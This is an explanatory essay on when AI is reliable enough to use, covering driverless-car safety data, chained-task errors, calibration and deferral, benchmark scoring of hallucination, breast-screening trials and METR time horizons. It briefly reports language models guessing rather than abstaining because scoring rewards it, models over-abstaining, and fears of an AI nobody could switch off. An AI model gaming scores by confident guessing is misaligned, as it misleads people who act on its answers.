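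In a later experiment, Shariff and colleagues told some people about this common overconfidence. Those people rated their own driving at about the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd. They demanded less of human drivers, but about as much of driverless cars as before. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) found that people would tolerate driverless cars four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, though half of the 499 respondents hoped for about a hundredth of the current risk.

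These demands are partly reasonable. The average crash rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, careful driver may be safer than a car that beats that average by 10%. People outside the car have different interests because they can't choose who drives past them. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

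Driverless cars have now driven far enough to be compared with these thresholds. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles with no human driver. By Waymo's figures, they had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while average drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than average drivers would have had.

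An independent IIHS study counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

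Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers a longer period and only crashes with injuries. Waymo also adjusts the human baseline for where its taxis drive, which in San Francisco is mostly in busy districts. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, puts the human crash rate for that mix of streets more than 30% above the county average.

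Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including impaired ones, a limitation that TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also raises. Neither study supports a firm comparison of deaths. At the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles that Scanlon and colleagues give, average drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's whole distance. The results also apply only to Waymo. Its competitors report their crashes but not their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

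Even so, Waymo went far beyond the 10% threshold with a taxi service, before anyone could buy one of its cars, which weakens RAND's assumption that the cars need wide release to improve. With 82% fewer injury crashes, its cars are more than five times as safe as average drivers on that measure, better than the level Liu and colleagues found tolerable. Yet Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 71% of American adults would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He has a point, since waiting for flawless cars would lead to more deaths. But it is fair to ask that a car be at least as safe as a sober, attentive driver.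 That standard is higher than matching the average driver, and researchers can't yet measure it well from crash records.

### Chains of steps

Suppose a job has 20 steps and any error ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the job correctly only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A person who gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds on 82% of jobs, so a gap of four percentage points at each step becomes a gap of 46 points over the whole job.

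Economists call this kind of production an O-ring process, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains* explains that the economist Michael Kremer modelled it in 1993 by multiplying the qualities of the components instead of adding them.

The quality levels of the steps in making a product multiply, so a weak step does more damage when the rest of the work is valuable. If using AI lowers the quality of one step from 99% to 90%, the product loses about 9% of its expected value. On a $1,000 website that is about $90, which the saved labour may well cover. On a $1 million clinical trial it is about $90,000. So an AI that is good enough for cheap products may have to match people before anyone should use it on expensive ones.

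The 36% figure assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. A system that notices and repairs four-fifths of its errors has an effective success rate of 99% per step, the same as the person's. Errors may also cluster. If they all fell on the same few difficult jobs, the AI would still complete 95% of jobs correctly.

Checking along the way also helps, if someone can tell whether a half-finished job is going well. If a person checks only the finished job and the AI starts again after each failure, it needs an average of 56 steps for each good result. If the person checks every five steps and the AI repeats only the block that failed, the average falls to 26. Checking time falls by the same proportion if it is proportional to the number of steps checked.

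In *O-Ring Automation* (January 2026), Gans and Goldfarb applied Kremer's model to automation and found another reason why a machine need not match people at every step. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better.

As a simplified example, suppose a product needs two tasks, and its quality is the quality of one multiplied by the quality of the other. A worker who spends half a day on each reaches 50% on both, so the product's quality is 25%. If a whole day on one task would raise its quality to 100%, a machine that does the other at 30% raises the product's quality to 30%, even though it is much worse than the worker at that task. The effect depends on how much the extra time helps. If the worker already reached 95% on both tasks, the product would be at about 90%, and the machine would have to do better than that to be worth using.

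Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a firm can't decide on automation one task at a time, because automating one changes the gain from automating the others. Sometimes automation is profitable only if the firm automates several tasks together.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that let AI carry out several consecutive steps as a chain. It finds that assigning each step by comparative advantage can then be a mistake. Suppose a person has the advantage at the third of five steps. Giving the person that step means interrupting the AI, explaining the work so far and then handing it back, which may cost the firm more than the AI's extra errors. If so, the firm should leave the step to the AI, even though the person would do it better. The paper also finds that productivity doesn't rise in proportion to AI quality. In the 20-step example, raising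 the AI's success rate from 95% to 99% per step more than doubles the number of good results.

### Results that no person has achieved

Some people want AI to do what nobody has managed, such as proving a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. An AI that did only as well as those mathematicians would fail too.

AI passed this threshold in 2026. Futurism quoted OpenAI's announcement that AI had, for the first time, autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics. But an AI needs to exceed people only in its best work to solve such a problem. An AI that fails on 99 out of 100 conjectures may still prove one that no person could, and if a computer can check the proofs, the failures waste little more than computing time. In the break-even rule, H is then enormous and v is tiny, so a very low success rate is enough.

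Many mathematicians doubt that such results are what their field most needs. Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, the discipline's highest honour, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. He said this in support of the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, which more than 2,100 mathematicians had signed when Columbia News published *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, also endorsed the declaration. In July 2026 he spoke to the International Congress of Mathematicians about why the field needs to ask philosophical questions about its goals, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He and other Fields medalists have also argued that solving problems is only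 a proxy for understanding.

AI companies are spending heavily on automating proof because they believe it is key to a more general ability to reason, Columbia News reports. A proof that no mathematician can follow could therefore still be a success for the company, even if it is of little use to the field.

The medalists' argument is convincing for theorems that people value mainly for the ideas in their proofs. If the aim is understanding, a system that explains a difficult paper well may be more useful than one that proves a new theorem unintelligibly, and it can do this without being better than a good mathematician. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, sees "fantastic possibilities" in AI as a research assistant, though she thinks this is only a small part of how people now use it. The argument is weaker where people want the result itself.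 An airline can save fuel with a better scheduling algorithm whether or not anyone understands why it works. Mathematicians can also study an AI's proof as they study each other's, so they may come to understand a problem after AI has solved it.

### Whether the largest benefits need superhuman AI

A similar dispute concerns what society as a whole stands to gain. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued for pursuing highly capable AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thinks it could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would achieve in 50 to 100.

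He reasons that much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that many more brilliant researchers would make such discoveries much more often. He accepts that experiments, clinical trials and regulation would slow progress, but expects powerful AI to find ways around some of the delays.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think those delays matter more than Amodei thinks they do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the whole factory. If AI is similar, most of its benefits will come from hospitals, firms and governments learning to use it, and more capable models will do little to speed up that learning.

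Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, takes the prospect of superhuman AI more seriously and wants to prevent some forms of it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that "tool AI" can provide most of the benefits, and objects to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist would still be a tool, because it does one job under human direction. Aguirre and Amodei agree that superhuman performance can be valuable, but disagree about whether society needs it in a general system that acts on its own.

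The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are more concerned with who gains from AI. They want developers to aim for "machine usefulness", their term for AI that enhances people's abilities instead of replacing them. MIT Sloan's *What is machine usefulness?* explains that they think this would do more for productivity, and that they fear the pursuit of machines that outperform people will shift power from workers to management and widen inequality. Their remedies include a graduated corporate tax and giving people ownership of the data that developers use to build AI. Limiting AI's abilities would not be enough to prevent the harm they fear, because managers could use even a mediocre system to replace staff.

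Different evidence would bear on each of these views. Amodei's view would gain support if stronger models led to more approved treatments, not just more drug candidates waiting for trials. If models kept improving while medicine and productivity advanced at their usual pace, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. AI proofs of open problems support Amodei's view of what AI can discover, but they don't show how fast discoveries reach patients, since a proof needs no clinical trial. Aguirre's case depends on whether specialised or closely supervised systems can match general, autonomous ones on the same problems. To test Acemoglu and Johnson's view, researchers could compare output and wages at firms that use AI to assist staff with those at firms that use the same AI to replace them. Much of this evidence will arrive slowly, because trials and reorganisations take years.

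The dispute affects how much people would lose under a ban on superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. If tools can provide most of the benefits, people would lose little from a ban. If Amodei is right about medicine, people would die of diseases that AI could have cured sooner, much as Kalra and Groves argued that people would die while regulators waited for perfect cars. But a regulator can take an unsafe car off the road after a few crashes, whereas supporters of a ban fear a system that nobody could switch off.

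People who think society doesn't need superintelligence may still oppose banning it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting who can build advanced AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few organisations. They would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse.

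## How knowing its limits makes a system more useful

An AI that is less accurate than a person can still improve on that person's results if its confidence shows which cases it will probably get wrong. Suppose a person would get 90 of 100 cases right and an AI would get 80. The AI answers the 70 cases it is most certain about and gets 65 right. It passes the other 30, of which it would have got only 15 right, to the person, who gets 26 right. Together they get 91 right, and the person handles 30 cases instead of 100.

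If the AI picked the 30 cases at random, it would get 56 of its 70 right and the person would get 27 of the 30 right, for a total of 83. Using the confidence signal to pick them adds eight correct answers, for a total of 91. To reach 91 with a random hand-over, the AI would have to be about 91% accurate, so the signal helps as much here as raising the AI's accuracy by roughly 11 percentage points.

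The pair beats the person alone because the AI does better than the person on the cases it keeps. A person who gets 90 of the 100 cases right, including 26 of the 30 hard ones, gets 64 of the other 70 right, while the AI gets 65. An AI can be worse than a person on average and still be better on the cases it finds easy.

Deferral means passing a case to a person or another system. Abstention means declining to answer, whether or not anyone else takes the case. Both depend on a measure of confidence that people can trust.

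### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The statistician A. P. Dawid set out the idea in 1982 using weather forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a system gets 40 of 50 answers right at 90% confidence and 30 of 50 right at 60% confidence. It is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and well calibrated in the second. The average gap, weighted by group size, is called the expected calibration error, and here it is 5 points.

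Deferral depends on the AI being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and a low calibration error doesn't guarantee this. An AI that gets 80% of cases right and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which cases to hand over, so the pair would be back at 83. A system that is overconfident by the same amount on every case still ranks its cases correctly, and its owner can correct the numbers using cases with known answers.

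Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested three ways to get a confidence figure from small open language models: asking the model how likely its answer was to be right, asking whether the answer was correct and reading off the probability the model assigned to "yes", and asking before it answered whether it knew the answer. Training can damage these signals. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 9 percentage points wider after developers had trained the models to favour preferred answers than after the previous training stage.

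### How much to hand over

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a system should decline a case. Suppose a wrong decision costs $100 and referring a case costs $20. If the system is right with probability p, letting it decide costs $100 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than $20 when p is above 80%. The system should therefore decide those cases and refer the rest.

With a higher threshold, the system decides a smaller share of cases (its coverage) but is usually more accurate on them. The table extends the opening example to other levels of coverage.

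| Cases the AI decides | AI gets right | Person gets right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90 of 100 | 90 |
| 40 | 39 of 40 | 53 of 60 | 92 |
| 70 | 65 of 70 | 26 of 30 | 91 |
| 100 | 80 of 100 | – | 80 |

The person and the AI together are most accurate when the AI decides only 40 cases. Letting it decide 70 halves the person's caseload but adds one error, which a firm sorting invoices would probably accept and a cancer clinic might not.

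Chow's rule gives each referral a fixed cost, but the person who receives the case also makes mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, allow for this. In their model, people should accept the AI's decision when its confidence is at least:

a − λ/(1 + β)

Here a is the person's accuracy, λ is the amount deducted for their effort, and β is the penalty for a wrong decision, on a scale where a right one is worth 1. If the person is 90% accurate and λ is 0.1, the threshold is 85% when β is 1 and 89% when β is 9. This is the same rule as for work that nobody checks, applied to one case at a time.

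The formula assumes that the person is equally accurate on every case. Developers can drop that assumption with a method called learning to defer, which trains the system on people's past decisions as well as the correct answers. If the AI's confidence on a blurred scan is 60% and doctors read such scans correctly only half the time, the AI should keep the case. If its confidence is 90% on a scan that doctors almost never misread, it may do better to pass the scan to a doctor. The method needs many records of human decisions, and those records go out of date when the staff change.

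### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of scoring AI discourages models from admitting they don't know an answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

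They propose that each question state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) shows that this is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for a target of 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), and 9 for a target of 0.9. With a penalty of 3, answering at 80% confidence gains 0.2 points on average, while answering at 60% confidence loses 0.6.

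Better knowledge alone would not stop language models from guessing. They learn spelling well because it follows regular patterns, but an obscure person's birthday follows none. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts after its initial training will be at least close to the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get about 20% or more wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that a model can still avoid these errors by abstaining.

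The published version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests how scoring affects a simple remedy. The model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy lowered the accuracy of all four leading models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro's, which fell from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the remedy raised all four scores, including Gemini's, from 0.46 to 0.55. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

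The arithmetic is sound, but scoring may not be the main reason models still guess. Developers can train models to abstain even if this lowers their scores, and OpenAI apparently did. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate than the older o4-mini because it abstained often, but it made far fewer errors. Changing the scoring would make that choice easier for a company that cares about its leaderboard rank. It would not ensure that a model can estimate its own chance of being right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out about an equivalent rule.

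### Results on tests that penalise errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one. The models have no search tools and are told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

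When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but answered about 49% of the questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, even though its accuracy was 36%.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 33 in a spring 2026 edition and 44 that September. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, on revised questions that lowered most models' scores. Part of the rise reflects greater knowledge, since the highest accuracy went from 39% to 68%.

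Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model in November but came third on net score. Its 68% accuracy and net score of 46 imply that it got 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave no answer or a partly right one to the rest. The table shows how the two would compare under different penalties for wrong answers if each model's answers stayed the same.

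| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable is the better choice for someone brainstorming quiz questions who will look up every answer anyway, but Carbon is better for someone who will act on the answers without checking them.

Models can also abstain too much. Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. The rest are abstentions and partly right answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in November, 4%, but it was not among the top three on net score, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that can answer very few questions correctly can still have a low hallucination rate if it abstains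 on the others.

AA-Omniscience doesn't show whether a model can adjust to different stakes. Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open models by stating a confidence target in each question. With a target of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, so the wording affected abstention far more than the target did.

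Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly. Larger models may do better, since the four in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more as penalties rose. But a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is taking the penalties into account.

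A more dependable approach is to take a confidence figure from the model and apply the threshold with ordinary software. In Moon's test, this clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a target of 50%, after he had corrected the confidence figures using known answers to the same questions. When he based the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the "I abstain" line at a target of 75%. Firms should therefore set thresholds using cases from their own work.

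Firms that buy a finished product often can't control how confident it must be before it answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test for products that answer questions from a customer's documents. The test applies a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile at 80% confidence or more, without giving the products this information. The test therefore measures how cautious the products are as sold, which is what a buyer would want to know.

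### Breast screening

Breast screening suits deferral because most mammograms are normal and many countries have two radiologists read each one. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated deferral using records from the German screening programme. The AI scored each exam from 0 to 1, cleared those below a low threshold and flagged those above a high one. Radiologists decided the exams in between without seeing the AI's verdict, because seeing it might have biased them.

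The table gives results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two screening sites that supplied none of the training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers a reader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy women a reader clears.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams the AI correctly clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
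| Deferral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, set to clear more exams | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, set to catch more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

Working alone, the AI missed more cancers and raised more false alarms than the average radiologist. With deferral, it did better than the radiologist on both counts, because it decided only the exams it scored clearly high or low. The last two rows show the trade-off among workload, missed cancers and false alarms.

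The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept all the AI's confident verdicts. It also left out cancers that both of the original radiologists had missed, so it can't show whether the AI would have caught them. The company Vara funded the study and employed several of its authors.

*Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* (Allegretto) describes a later Dutch study with a similar design. According to the radiologists' association RSNA, the AI estimated each exam's probability of cancer and how uncertain that probability was. Two radiologists read the uncertain exams, and the AI decided the others. Radiologists' workload fell by 38%, with no change in how many cancers were found or how many women were called back. The radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was uncertain about. People who receive only the hard cases often look less accurate than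 they used to, as in the opening example, where the person's accuracy is 90% overall but 87% on the cases handed over.

The MASAI trial tested AI in a working breast-screening programme in Sweden, randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. Because a radiologist still read every exam, the trial supports using AI to direct human attention but doesn't show that AI should decide cases itself.

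*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did not establish the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, because a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

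Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that screening found 29% more cancers. The rates imply about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, in-situ ones, which makes this less of a worry but doesn't rule it out. Even if the AI prevented no interval cancers, a programme short of radiologists would value the reduced workload.

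### When people and AI do better together

In many systems, the AI advises a person on every case instead of handling some cases alone, and the person makes the final decision. If the AI is better than the person, the pair can easily beat the person working alone, since the person can just copy the AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why anyone would then keep the person, legal and ethical reasons aside. The harder test is complementarity, which requires the pair to do better than either the person or the AI alone.

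*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions.

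The results depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, combining them with the AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that where the AI did better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. AI has improved a great deal since these experiments and now outperforms people on more tasks. On some of these tasks, giving a person a veto may do more harm than good.

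A person and an AI can also gain more from working together when they make different mistakes. Suppose the person gets 10 cases in 100 wrong and the AI gets 20 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about two cases, so someone who always knew which of them to trust could get about 98 right. If the AI gets every case wrong that the person does, even a perfect choice between them would get only 90 right.

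Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied this with 4,800 images, many of them obscured by visual noise. They used a statistical model to combine the answers of people and image-recognition programs, taking into account how confident each was. The correlation between a person and a program was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two programs. Because of this lower correlation, a person and a program could do better together than two people or two programs, provided they were similarly accurate. A person paired with AlexNet, an older and weaker program, did not always do better than two people.

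Two studies from 2026 found that AI systems could gain accuracy by deferring to people on the right questions, but that those questions are hard to identify. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. Perfect deferral, which hands exactly those questions to people, would have raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to about 78%. Deferral based on the AI's confidence reached only 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) used 3,957 questions from safety-related tasks. Perfect deferral would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but none of the methods it tested gave a consistent gain.

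*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proposes that most pairs fail because their errors overlap too much, perhaps because people and AI use similar shortcuts or learned from the same material. This explanation is plausible for language models, which learn from human writing, but it can't account for the whole shortfall in the two 2026 studies, where the errors overlapped little enough to allow gains of 9 to 13 points.

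The most accurate AI is not always the best one to work with, because a person and an AI gain from working together only where they differ. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an AI whose errors fall mostly on cases it is unsure about. A person takes over those cases anyway, so the errors do little harm. Developers could therefore improve the pair's results by making the AI better on the cases it will keep, even if that makes it worse on the others. This argument is sound in principle, but the benefit did not appear in practice when Bansal and colleagues trained systems this way. The pair's expected results usually improved, but those calculations assumed that the AI's confidence was accurate. When calculated from actual right and wrong decisions, the results got worse on all four real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and hospital deaths.

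People also trust AI advice at the wrong times. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they had its help than when they worked without it. Xu and colleagues found that showing people the AI's top two answers on uncertain questions raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain came mainly from people adopting right answers rather than catching wrong ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people become less vigilant after seeing many accurate outputs in a row, so a more reliable AI's remaining errors may be harder to catch. People also reject good advice because they don't understand it.

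Advice can still work well. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made stock-ordering decisions with recommendations from a language model that built on a standard ordering formula. They did better than both people with the formula and the language model with the formula, beating the better of the two by about 10%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a theory of when to expect such gains. Advice from even a weak AI helps if the person and the AI have mostly different information. If they have mostly the same information, a weak AI does more harm than good because people give its advice too much weight. In both cases, once the AI is strong enough, people lose more by misusing its advice than they add with their own knowledge, so it is better to let the AI decide alone.

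### Confident errors and missing experts

Deferral doesn't catch errors that the AI makes confidently. In the opening example, the AI gets five of its 70 cases wrong, and nobody checks them. If those five are all the same rare cancer, the pair's total of 91 doesn't show a serious failure. A clinic could have a person recheck a random tenth of the cases the AI keeps. This would find, on average, one error in every two batches of 100. Over several months that is enough to reveal a pattern, but it wouldn't protect most of the patients affected.

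Confident errors are most likely when the cases change. If a hospital buys a new type of scanner, for example, the AI may misread some of the new images and still be as confident as before. Leibig and colleagues' thresholds worked well at two new screening sites, but Moon's corrections failed on a new set of questions, so a firm can't assume, without testing, that a threshold will work on new cases.

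When a system hands hard cases to a person, the person's workload may also fall by less than their caseload. The opening example cut the caseload by 70%, but hard cases take longer. If each one takes twice as long as the average case, the person saves only 40% of their time.

Sometimes nobody is available to take the case. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over at a difficult turn, though it may be able to pull over, which is a form of abstention. A rural clinic may have no specialist within a day's travel. Under Chow's rule, a higher referral cost lowers the confidence the AI needs to decide a case itself. If a wrong decision costs $100 and a referral costs $60 in travel and delay, the AI should decide every case where its confidence is above 40%. With a $20 referral, the threshold is 80%.

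## Choosing a measure of progress to project

A firm that knows its break-even success rate can test today's AI systems against it. To estimate when a later system will reach that rate, the firm needs a measure of progress that it can extrapolate, and most test scores are bad for this.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 40% two years ago, 60% last year and 80% this year. A straight line through those scores reaches 100% next year and 120% the year after, which is impossible. Scores level off near the top because the test has no harder questions left, even if AI is improving as fast as ever. Percentages are just as uninformative near zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was substantially more capable.

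Moving to a harder test when the old one saturates doesn't produce a long trend, because 60% on the new test isn't comparable with 60% on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone in 2013, who could perhaps have extended the trend in speech recognition scores by two years but could not have known that reading comprehension scores would rise sharply after 2016.

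A measure worth projecting has to cover everything from the systems of several years ago to ones far better than today's. A given score has to mean the same thing in 2028 as it did in 2022. The measure also needs a link to something people care about. A hospital can't use a forecast that AI will score 4.4 on some scale unless somebody can say what a system with that score can do.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) adds a stricter requirement: each extra unit should represent the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a new model is a large improvement or a small one. Lewis thinks no existing measure of AI meets this requirement. He is probably right, but forecasters can still use a scale with uneven units once they know roughly where the units are uneven.

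### Time horizons

METR uses human working time as its scale. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, using two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter tasks. The shortest tasks take a programmer about a second, and the longest take an expert more than a working day. No single benchmark had been easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs.

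METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays people to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (√(1 × 4)), while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow attempt matters less. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

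METR then runs each agent six times on every task. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When a task's length t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

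The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. With natural logarithms, σ(x) is 80% when x is log 4, which gives a task length of h/4^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.59. The curve then predicts a success rate of about 66% on a four-hour task.

The values below come from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gave them in October 2026. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

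| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
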